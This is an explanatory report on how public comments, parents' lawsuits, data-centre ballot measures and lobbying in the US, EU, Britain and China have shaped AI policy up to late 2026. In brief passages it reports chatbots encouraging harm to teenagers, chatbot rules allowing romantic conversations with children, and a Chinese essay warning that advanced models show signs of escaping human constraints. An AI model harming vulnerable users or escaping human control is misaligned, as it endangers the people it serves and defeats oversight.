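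This favours anyone who can pay for experts. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) compared almost 1,700 comments with what happened to more than 30 rules between 1994 and 2001. Only comments from businesses predicted how the final rules differed from the drafts. Businesses did even better on rules where they sent a larger share of the comments.

Carpenter and colleagues studied 264,709 comments on the financial rules that followed the 2008 crash. Wealthier organisations commented more often, and agencies were more likely to take up their wording. Organisations with more members did no better. Much of the wealthier organisations' advantage seemed to come from legal and technical skill, and hardly any from campaign donations or total spending on lobbying. If that is right, free help from lawyers and engineers might do more for poorer groups at the comment stage than limits on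 donations would. However, the researchers looked for the wording in the rules' preambles, which explain the rules but aren't binding. An earlier study of Securities and Exchange Commission rules also found no link between a commenter's resources and its success.

Public comments sometimes change rules. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of economically important rules, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Agencies agreed to more than half of the requests for clearer wording, but to far fewer of the requests to change the policy itself.

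### Do thousands of comments help?

Campaign groups often ask their supporters to send the same comment. Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* describes earlier research on 1,049 such campaigns aimed at 22 environmental rules. The agency cited the form letters less often than detailed comments, and its final rules matched them less closely.

Judge-Lord thinks this comparison is slightly unfair, because an environmental group's form letters and its lawyers' comments are parts of one campaign. A fairer test is whether the whole coalition did better when it brought in the public. Judge-Lord checked whether each coalition got what it wanted in a random sample of rules, and found little evidence that public pressure directly helped.

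Mass comment campaigns may help indirectly. Members of Congress were more likely to contact an agency when groups had mobilised the public, and coalitions with more members of Congress on their side were more successful. But those members mostly sided with business coalitions, while public interest groups ran most of the campaigns. Fake comments, like the millions that the Federal Communications Commission received in 2017, give agencies another reason not to decide by the number of comments on each side.

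### Ten thousand comments on the AI Action Plan

The US government has mostly requested comments on AI without proposing a rule, so the duty to respond to them doesn't apply. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examined one such request, a 2024 consultation on whether to restrict AI models that anyone can download, along with consultations in Australia and Colombia. The US consultation drew 326 comments, about three-quarters of them from individuals. Aaronson and Moreno found that none of the three governments had advertised its consultation widely or shown commenters what it did with their views.

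But a government can agree with commenters without saying so. Many anonymous commenters in the American consultation wanted open models to stay legal, and that July officials recommended against restricting these models for the time being. Meta and IBM had asked for the same thing, so it is hard to tell whether the individual commenters made any difference.

In February 2025 the US government published a *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* and said that it would take responses "into consideration" (Kelly, 2025, *NSF Seeks Public Comment on Development of a National AI Action Plan*). It received 10,068 responses. *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by the think tank IFP that used AI to sort the responses, found that about 93% came from individuals. Around 95% of the individuals' comments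 concerned copyright, many of them about the effect on artists, and over 90% were very short and negative.

The organisations' comments were longer and more varied. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) examines 45 of them closely. Google, Meta and OpenAI wanted federal law to override state AI laws. Microsoft and IBM talked more about trust and voluntary standards, while Anthropic wanted mandatory tests for national security risks. Civil rights groups asked for bias audits and ways to compensate people harmed by AI systems.

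Carvão and colleagues also had a language model sort the full set of comments, but those results are harder to use because the "civil society" category of 9,318 comments mixes private individuals and charities with trade associations and JPMorgan Chase.

The White House published the plan in July 2025. The table shows what happened to some of the main requests. It is based mostly on the comparison in *AI in every home*, by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

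| Request | Who asked | In the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| More data centres and energy | AI companies, industry associations | Yes, with faster permits than commenters had suggested |
| AI education and retraining | Universities, Amazon, Google | Yes |
| Stronger export controls | Think tanks, Anthropic | Yes |
| Overriding state AI laws | Google, Meta, OpenAI, investors | Partly: agencies may hold back money from states with strict laws |
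| Protection for copyright | Nearly all the individuals | No |
| A national privacy law | Many organisations | No |
| Limits on high-risk uses of AI | Many organisations | No |
| Action against "woke AI" | A few organisations | Yes, as a top priority |

Roughly 8,800 people raised copyright, and the plan doesn't mention it. OpenAI and Google had both asked the government to support their right to train models on copyrighted work, so they didn't get what they wanted either. But they were already training on such work, and the plan left them free to continue until a court ruled otherwise.

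*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by comparing the topics in the comments with those in the plan. The plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns and gave less room to individuals' worries about how AI affects people's lives. As with the earlier comparison with companies' comments, this overlap doesn't prove influence. The administration evidently had its own agenda, since it made action against "woke AI" a priority even though few commenters had asked for it.

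### Parents and chatbots

Parents whose children died after using chatbots got much faster results than the people who wrote about copyright. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of talking to invented characters on the chatbot service Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide.

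Unlike commenters, the parents who sued could quote the conversations in court documents, where reporters and legislators could read them, and the companies had to answer. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A week later it promised parental controls, which it introduced at the end of September.

On September 16, Garcia, Matthew Raine and another mother testified to a Senate subcommittee led by Josh Hawley. Hours earlier, Sam Altman had announced that OpenAI would try to estimate users' ages and apply stricter rules to teenagers. In late October Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The next day, Character.AI said it would stop letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters.

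The parents probably did influence these companies. They had identified a particular fault, OpenAI admitted it, and the product changed within weeks. But the companies were also under other pressure at the time. Reuters had reported in August that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, 44 attorneys general had written to AI companies, and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into seven of them. OpenAI and Character.AI deny that they caused the deaths. OpenAI argued in court that Adam had broken its terms of use. Garcia had sued both Character.AI and Google, and in January 2026 they agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no jury will decide those cases.

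New laws followed, though not all the ones the parents wanted.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law | Companions must respond to signs of suicidal thinking and regularly remind users that they are not human | In force since November 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | Similar duties, extra protection for minors, and a right for injured users to sue | Signed October 2025, in force since January 2026 |
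| California's AB 1064 | Would have kept companions from minors unless they were not foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm | Vetoed October 2025 |
| AI LEAD Act (federal) | Would let people sue over AI systems as defective products | Introduced September 2025 |
| GUARD Act (federal) | Would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks | Introduced October 2025 |

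Washington and Oregon passed their own chatbot laws in 2026. The link between the parents and the law is clearest in California, where state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 three months after Garcia sued. She testified for the bill, but late amendments weakened it so much that some child safety groups withdrew their support. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and, on the same day, vetoed the stricter AB 1064, which industry groups had campaigned against. The parents helped to get a law passed, but the final version was one that companies could accept.

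The Kids Online Safety Act suggests that politicians can refuse even grieving parents. Parents who blamed social media for their children's deaths lobbied for the bill for years. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it, and in the autumn of 2026 AI companies were still lobbying over a later version.

Several things probably made chatbots different. The transcripts made the harm easy to understand, and a company could add parental controls without changing its whole business. State legislatures could act without waiting for Congress. Child safety groups also had supporters in both parties and years of experience from the fight over social media.

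Few other people worried about AI can use this route. People may never learn that hiring software rejected them unfairly, and no one can testify as a victim of a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

### Forty of 41

Residents who oppose data centres sometimes have more power than any witness, because they can decide the matter by vote. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). In the spring, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* had listed only five for the whole year.

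Other counts differ slightly. Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping* reports that the industry lost 43 of 44 votes, and Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, cites Ballotpedia's count of 46 losses in the 47 measures decided that year by November 4. In all of these counts, the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Even there, voters only rejected a requirement for public hearings before the town approved large industrial projects, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

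Many of the measures limited or paused data centres rather than banning them outright. The most common in the Midwest was a cap on electricity demand, typically 25 megawatts, which allows an ordinary data centre but not the enormous ones that AI companies want. Some were pauses of about six months. One of the strictest, in Kansas, is a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

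Opponents won by wide margins. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77% of voters across all the measures rejected data centre development. In Piqua, Ohio, voters also removed three city commissioners who had approved a Meta project, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*.

These margins probably overstate opposition in the country as a whole. A town usually votes on data centres because somebody there is angry enough to organise, and residents started more than half of the measures. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a statewide poll in which 55% of Ohio adults opposed data centres in their communities, compared with 76% to 87% in many of the Ohio towns that voted.

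The campaign group Data Center Resistance says companies and their allies outspent residents by about 100 to 1. If that is right, it is good evidence that spending couldn't make up for an unpopular position, but the group has no reason to be cautious with the figure.

### What the opposition has stopped

The most quoted figures on blocked projects come from Data Center Watch, described in Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025). Data Center Watch found that local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion by June. 10a Labs, an AI security company, runs Data Center Watch and says no client pays for it.

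The second total covers eight blocked projects and nine delayed ones. One delayed project near Atlanta, worth $17 billion, accounts for about a sixth of that total, though the county had only paused development for 180 days. The researchers rely on news reports, legal filings and social media, so more press coverage could make opposition seem to grow faster than it did. Construction was also booming, which gave people more projects to oppose.

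Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* makes the opposition look much weaker. It reports that more than 300 local bans have delayed only three developments, totaling 2.3 gigawatts. Another 38 gigawatts should come online by 2027. The two sources count different things. Residents can stop a project at a hearing or in court without a ban, and many towns probably passed bans before anyone proposed building there.

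The November votes will mostly affect future projects. In Ohio, projects that already have permits will largely go ahead, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), and state laws often protect approved projects from later changes in local rules. Existing data centres may become more valuable because they will face less new competition, so some of the companies that residents voted against could profit from the result.

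### The case for building

The Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation puts past and planned investment in the state's data centres at $40 billion through 2030. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade association, says towns that reject projects will lose jobs and tax revenue.

Tax revenue from a data centre can be a serious benefit for a small town, but the amount depends on the deal. In Sunbury, Ohio, where voters banned large data centres, property tax breaks for a planned $2 billion Amazon project could have lasted more than 30 years. Companies also spend much of their investment on chips and other equipment made elsewhere, and a finished data centre employs far fewer people than building it does.

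The industry's better argument is that people in Sunbury use online services too, and the computers that run them would have nowhere to go if every town said no. A ban also does little about electricity bills, one of the voters' main complaints, because new demand raises prices across a whole region. If Amazon builds in the next county instead, Sunbury avoids the noise but may still pay more for power.

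### Why a town can say no

In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, residents needed 212 valid signatures to put a ban on the ballot. Hours before the deadline they were 20 short, but they collected more and finished with 229. More than three-quarters of voters then supported the ban. Common Dreams attributes this account to Angela Huffman, who helped lead the campaign. Petitions cannot put a federal AI law to a national vote.

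Residents also have the advantage of defending the status quo, which in Congress usually helps companies that oppose new rules. A data centre developer needs a change, typically in zoning, so residents only have to block it once. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% of voters rejected each of four zoning changes, which was enough to keep data centres off those sites.

Many states don't let residents start ballot measures, and a state legislature can often overrule its towns. Conserve Ohio, a group that helped residents draft their measures, is trying to get around the second problem with a state constitutional amendment that would ban data centres above 25 megawatts statewide. It hopes to put the amendment to voters in 2027.

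### Do these votes affect AI models?

The local measures regulate land, water and electricity, but they don't regulate how companies test their models. A company that can't build in Sunbury can train the same model in Texas, and people in Sunbury can still use it. If enough places refused, a shortage of computing power might slow AI development, but 2.3 gigawatts is too little to do that. Companies can also use smaller sites. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, some of which would fit under the usual cap.

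The votes could still affect rules on AI models by making politicians more willing to oppose AI companies. They could also have the opposite effect, since a member of Congress can satisfy many of these voters by making developers pay for their own electricity, without addressing whether a model is safe to release.

In an executive order of December 2025, President Trump told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those that protect children and most of those on data centre infrastructure. The order made no exception for state laws on the safety of frontier models.

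## How influence works in the European Union, Britain and China

No investor could legally spend money on an election in Britain or France as Marc Andreessen and Greg Brockman did in the American midterms. British law limits each outside campaign group to spending less than £1 million nationally in the year before a general election, and bans political advertising on television and radio. France bans companies from giving money to parties or candidates. China has no competitive national elections. Companies in all these places still try to influence AI policy, and they sometimes succeed with very little money.

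### Who drafts European law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the first draft of almost every EU law. The Parliament, which has 720 elected members, and the Council, where national ministers sit, each decide what changes they want. Negotiators from the three institutions then settle the final text in private talks called trilogues. Lobbyists therefore have most to gain from approaching the Commission before it writes a draft, and national governments near the end, when a few large countries can hold up a deal.

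The EU's transparency register records who is lobbying, how much they say they spend and whom they meet. Since December 2024, more than 1,400 Commission officials have had to refuse meetings with unregistered lobbyists and publish minutes of their meetings with registered ones, according to *Who really has the EU's ear?* (Kergueno, 2026). Members of the European Parliament must also list their meetings, but they can meet unregistered lobbyists. The Financial Times counted about 29,000 meetings between EU lawmakers and unregistered organisations, including the Heritage Foundation and China's mission to the EU, according to *Google fick 302 möten i Bryssel* (Dagens PS).

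Published totals for tech lobbying differ mainly because they cover different groups. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* totals lobbying spending by five American companies, and Euronews (2025) covers the ten biggest spenders. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) counts every tech company or association that declares at least €1 million, while Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* covers the whole sector.

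| Who the figure covers | Declared spending per year |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft | over €35m |
| The ten biggest tech spenders | €49m |
| The 23 that declare €1m or more | €73m |
| The whole digital industry | €151m |

Most of these totals come from LobbyControl and its partner Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaign against corporate influence in Brussels. The companies declared the underlying figures themselves, so the poor checking of entries in the register matters more here than the campaigners' views. LobbyControl suspects that some big companies declare too little, and it found at least 16 organisations whose figures looked implausibly high.

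None of the totals separates AI from other subjects, but the meeting records do to some extent. Tech lobbyists had 146 meetings with the European Commission in the first half of 2025, and AI came up in 58 of them, according to AppleInsider's *Apple spent more than ever lobbying politicians in the EU in 2025*.

Companies get more of the Commission's time than campaigners do. Charities and other non-governmental organisations (NGOs) make up 27% of the register but took part in only 16% of the 27,523 Commission meetings recorded between December 2024 and April 2026. The environmental group WWF has nonetheless had more meetings with the Commission and MEPs since mid-2024 than any other organisation, with 431 compared with Google's 302. WWF still largely failed to stop the EU from weakening its environmental rules. It had mostly met Green and left-wing MEPs, who are a minority, while American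 companies met MEPs from across the political spectrum.

### The fight over foundation models

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring or policing, so companies that made general-purpose models wanted them kept out of that category.

OpenAI's staff first met Commission officials about the AI Act in June 2022. That September the company sent officials a seven-page paper, which Perrigo later obtained through freedom of information requests and reported on in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023). In the paper, OpenAI opposed an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work, and asked for exemptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions. The text that Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment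 and included an exemption close to what OpenAI wanted. Sam Altman was touring world capitals at the time, calling for AI regulation.

Parliament's text closely matched OpenAI's requests, but Google and Microsoft had also lobbied to keep general-purpose systems out of the high-risk category, so Parliament might have done the same without OpenAI's requests. OpenAI said officials had asked for its views. Parliament also added separate duties, which OpenAI said it supported, for foundation models, the large models that other products run on.

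European start-ups led the next round of lobbying. Mistral, a French company founded in April 2023, had 22 employees. Its chief lobbyist, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until the previous year and was close to President Macron. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) notes that O had called for more regulation as a minister, but then helped organise a letter from 150 companies warning that the Act would damage Europe's competitiveness. After Macron invited Mistral and another start-up, Dust, to dinner, Dust's founder wrote that, for the first time, he had seen the state make an announcement based on something he had said the week before.

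In Germany, the start-up Aleph Alpha met ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023. It argued that the EU should regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves, which became the German government's position.

On November 9, France, Germany and Italy came out against any rules for foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended that day's meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). The three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation", meaning codes of conduct without penalties, at least at first. Under their proposal, the AI Act would have covered the ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, the model it ran on, according to Fortune (2023). AI experts warned the German government against the idea in a letter on November 28, according to Verfassungsblog (2023).

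After 36 hours of talks in December, the negotiators agreed on basic transparency duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. At the time, only GPT-4 was thought to be above the threshold.

Whether the companies won depends on which earlier text the deal is compared with. The deal dropped most of the binding duties in Parliament's June text, including checks on fundamental rights, so the companies did well by that comparison. They lost compared with the three governments' proposal, because the law still had binding rules for models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final Act "perfectly manageable".

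The start-ups probably did influence the French and German positions. They made a specific request to the right people, and the governments then adopted it. But both governments already wanted a national AI champion, so they may not have needed much persuading. In April 2023, before Aleph Alpha's run of meetings, an internal memo advised the German economy ministry to make itself more visible in AI because the subject was getting so much press coverage.

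In February 2024 Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral, and some MEPs asked whether the start-up had been lobbying on Microsoft's behalf. Microsoft benefited from Mistral's lobbying, but no one has shown that the two companies planned it together.

### Writing the Code of Practice

The AI Act left many details to a Code of Practice, which describes how companies can meet their duties for general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted it with help from the Commission's AI Office. Nearly 400 organisations took part, and Google complained that they heavily outnumbered the companies that make models.

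But the companies had better access. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation based on interviews and leaked lobbying papers, found that the drafters held special workshops for model makers. Other participants mostly joined large online meetings where they couldn't unmute themselves. They submitted questions in advance and voted on which ones the officials should answer. Civil society groups didn't get their own workshop until after the third draft, when officials told them only minor changes were still possible.

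One change is especially good evidence of company influence. The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that companies would have to assess. Google and Microsoft, in identical wording, asked the drafters to make this optional, and the third draft made it optional. The third draft also reduced several copyright duties to "reasonable efforts". In March 2025 a group of MEPs protested that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the law, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

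The companies also had bargaining power because signing was voluntary. A code that no major AI company signed would have embarrassed the Commission, so the drafters had a reason to keep the companies happy that didn't apply to anyone else. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code, and Meta refused.

Civil society had mixed results. The final Code, published in July 2025, requires signatories to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Groups worried about catastrophe got much of what they wanted, but groups worried about discrimination lost. Writers and artists kept some protection. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) lists five copyright measures, including respecting website owners' opt-outs when collecting training data. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its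 critics* (2025) notes that some participants praised the process as inclusive but said its speed and the technical knowledge it required were barriers.

### The campaign to delay the Act

The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026. Industry groups asked for a delay of at least a year after the technical standards were ready, and Meta wanted to pause the whole Act. In October 2025 the Commission said it wasn't considering a pause, but the next month it proposed one in a package called the Digital Omnibus. At five workshops the Commission held while preparing the package, 114 of the 138 participants were companies and nine were civil society groups.

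Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the industry's requests with the Commission's proposal. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* describes what Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026.

| Change | Did industry ask for it? | Commission's proposal | Deal in May 2026 |
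|---|---|---|---|
| Start the high-risk rules later | Yes | Delay to late 2027 for many systems | December 2027 for most, August 2028 for AI built into products |
| Let companies skip the public database if they judge their own system exempt | Yes | Accepted | Rejected |
| Let companies use more sensitive personal data to check for bias | Yes | Accepted | Only where strictly necessary |
| Ban AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | Not a main request | Not included | Added |

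The EU's delay of its high-risk AI rules is weak evidence of lobbying because there was another good reason for it. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen said the standards and guidelines companies needed weren't ready, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. Joerg Heidrich, a lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, thought the original deadline was practically impossible to meet. Company staff dominate the bodies that write the standards, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), so companies may share some of the blame, but this doesn't show they delayed the standards on purpose.

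The proposals on the database and sensitive data are better evidence, because late standards don't explain them. Both closely matched industry requests, but Parliament and the member states rejected the database proposal and narrowed the one on sensitive data. Civil society groups had campaigned against both, but the EU's data protection authorities had also objected, and their opinion probably carried more weight.

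Some critics think companies got too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act still overregulates high-risk systems and that the changes only gave Brussels more time.

The Commission has also gained power over the largest AI companies. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose models, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had recorded and what they had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Uuk's employer, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for strict enforcement. Also in November, the Act's official advisory forum elected a campaigner from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe as one of its two chairs. The Commission has these powers because the EU kept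 binding rules for models in 2023, so the companies' partial defeat that year may matter more than the later delay.

### Britain: a few ministers decide

A British government with a majority controls most of the House of Commons' time, so a bill that ministers don't want rarely passes. Opponents of an AI bill in Britain may need to persuade only the prime minister or the technology secretary, whereas in the US Congress they may need to persuade dozens of senators.

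Outsiders can see less of the lobbying in Britain than in Brussels. Government departments publish lists of ministers' meetings, usually with only a few words on what each was about. The official lobbying register covers consultants who lobby for clients but not a company's own staff, and lobbyists don't have to report what they spend.

Journalists have filled in some of the gaps. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, dined with Altman in March and April 2025, and signed an agreement with OpenAI that July. The Guardian later reported that the two had discussed paying for everyone in Britain to have ChatGPT's premium version, which could have cost £2 billion. The idea did not go ahead.

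Companies also hire people who know how the government works. Rishi Sunak, who as prime minister hosted the first international AI safety summit in 2023, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025. George Osborne, a former chancellor, joined OpenAI that December. Sunak was temporarily banned from lobbying the British government for the companies, but he could still advise them on how ministers think.

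The best-funded outside voice is the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, which also advises governments around the world. Larry Ellison's foundation has given or promised it about £257 million since 2021, according to a 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports. Ellison co-founded Oracle, which sells databases and cloud computing to governments, and the institute urges governments to connect their data and use more AI. The institute says it makes its own policy decisions. Blair was enthusiastic about technology long before Ellison began donating, so the donations have probably done more to spread his views than to change them.

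The institute doesn't always win. In 2025 it supported the government's preferred plan to let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. Musicians and writers campaigned against it, and the House of Lords repeatedly voted to make companies disclose which work they had used. More than 11,000 people and organisations responded to the official consultation, and only about 3% backed the plan. The government defeated the Lords' amendments but had stopped supporting its own plan by spring 2026. In the American consultation described earlier, thousands of comments about copyright had no visible effect. The British campaigners were probably helped more by their famous supporters and the Lords' willingness to hold up a bill than by the number of responses.

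British parliamentary committees give critics another way to be heard. The committees can question ministers and executives in public. The government normally replies to their reports but can reject every recommendation. In 2024 a House of Lords committee warned that officials' reliance on technology companies for expertise risked regulatory capture. In September 2026 another parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill.

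Before the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised a law with binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. The bill was supposed to appear within months, but ministers kept putting it off. In early 2025 the Guardian reported that they wanted to stay in step with the new Trump administration. By then the campaign group ControlAI had begun collecting parliamentarians' signatures for regulation, but backbenchers and peers can't make the government introduce a bill.

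On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, incident reporting and independent checks. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, but he indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill.

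Burnham's statement shows that worry about losing control of AI has reached the top of the British government. The campaigners who spent two years briefing parliamentarians may have contributed, but so may the summer's incidents and AI companies' own warnings. Companies that don't want binding rules can also accept seeking a G20 agreement first, since that could take years.

### China: ideas that officials can use

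Chinese companies and scholars have little chance of forcing the government to do anything, so they try to supply ideas that officials will find useful. A ministry preparing rules consults universities, think tanks and companies' research institutes. It often publishes a draft for comment, then negotiates the final version with other ministries.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, traced some of these ideas in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024). Researchers at Tencent, for example, promoted the term "deep synthesis" as a more neutral name for the technology behind deepfakes. China's internet regulator then used the term in its 2022 rules on the subject. Tencent had apparently persuaded the government to describe the technology as having good uses as well as bad ones. The rules were still strict, so this is better evidence that Tencent influenced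 how the government described the technology than that it influenced the policy.

China's draft rules on generative AI, released in April 2023, made companies responsible for ensuring that their training data was accurate. Scholars and companies objected, and ministries concerned with economic growth helped write the final version. Issued that July, it instead required companies to take effective measures to improve the data, and it exempted systems not offered to the public. Outsiders can compare the two texts, but they can't tell whether the companies or the ministries had more influence on the changes.

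Experts sometimes speak to China's leaders directly. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured the Politburo, the party's top leaders, on AI. At the same session Xi Jinping called for systems to warn of AI risks and respond to emergencies. Two months earlier Xi had met business leaders including Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek. State media reported both meetings but little of what the guests said.

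Leaders use party journals to tell officials what to think, and scholars and officials use them to present arguments to leaders. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the party's main theory journal, published an essay on the difficulties of governing AI worldwide. It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, could threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

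The essay makes it harder to argue that only Americans worry about losing control of AI. It's weaker evidence of what Xi thinks, because the journal publishes many authors who don't all speak for the leadership. The essay could also serve a diplomatic purpose, because China wants a larger role in governing AI and proposed a new international AI organisation in 2025. The same month, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. That fits the essay's concerns, but Chinese officials had been working on AI safety standards for years. If the essay's warning starts appearing in party decisions and binding rules, that will be much stronger evidence that the leadership shares it.

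China has no public lobbying register, and ministries rarely publish the comments they receive. Think tanks send leaders confidential reports, and often judge their success by whether a leader writes a note on one. Such a note might be strong evidence of influence, but outsiders almost never see it. A researcher who relies on published articles may therefore overestimate the influence of scholars who write in public relative to those who advise in secret.

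### What takes the place of campaign money?

In Brussels, companies influence policy by meeting officials privately, helping with drafting and sitting on technical committees. In Britain, they also use think tanks and former politicians, and in China they supply expertise to ministries. American companies do most of these things in Washington too, and they also spend money on elections. Where election spending is limited, companies don't seem to put the same money into lobbying instead. Meta, for example, declares a little over €10 million a year for lobbying the EU, roughly what it spends in Washington in five or six months.

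The limits seem to change which companies have power. An American super PAC can frighten a legislator who disagrees with it, but a company in Paris or Berlin needs a minister who wants to help. This favours local firms that politicians hope will become national champions. With 22 employees and a well-connected lobbyist, Mistral may have done more to change France's position than Google or Microsoft could have done with much larger budgets.

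American campaign money may still affect European policy through the White House. In February 2025 Joel Kaplan, a senior Meta executive, said the company would seek Trump's help whenever it felt that EU rules discriminated against it. That spring the American mission to the EU complained about the Code of Practice and urged the Commission to pause the AI Act. Trump has repeatedly threatened tariffs over Europe's digital rules. He has his own reasons for defending American companies, so donations may not explain any of this. But European limits on election spending don't apply to American elections, so a company can still help elect a president who then puts pressure on Brussels.

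## Three American fights over AI law

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, so the binding American rules come from a few states. Companies and safety groups have fought over the content of those rules, while the White House and much of the industry have asked Congress to override them. These disputes suit process tracing because they left a record of drafts, letters and votes.

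### California's two bills

In California, the outside groups that "sponsor" a bill often help write it. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 with three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, the youth group Encode and the Economic Security Project's California branch. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors, and take reasonable care that the model didn't cause mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

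Anthropic had the clearest effect on the bill's wording. In July 2024 it wrote to Wiener that it would support the bill if he changed it. It wanted the state to punish companies for disasters rather than for weak precautions, and it opposed a new agency for frontier models. In August a committee removed the agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had happened. Wiener said the changes addressed Anthropic's main concerns. Dario Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Other companies had made similar complaints, but Wiener's explanation is strong evidence that Anthropic influenced the changes.

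The changes didn't win over the bill's other opponents. OpenAI wrote that such rules should be federal and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it, and more than 100 start-up founders signed a letter against it. Eight of California's Democratic members of Congress, including Zoe Lofgren, urged Newsom to veto it, and Nancy Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Elon Musk, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, and a similar number of actors and film-makers supported the bill. The legislature passed it by wide margins, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

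Newsom's veto message offers some clues about who persuaded him. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, whatever people used them for, and might give the public a false sense of security. Lofgren and several academics had also wanted the law to focus on uses. But Newsom rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that California might well need its own rules if Congress did nothing. Exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models, so that limit can't have been his main objection.

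| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
| Shutdown ability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Reporting of safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected, but fewer employees qualify |
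| Largest fines | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

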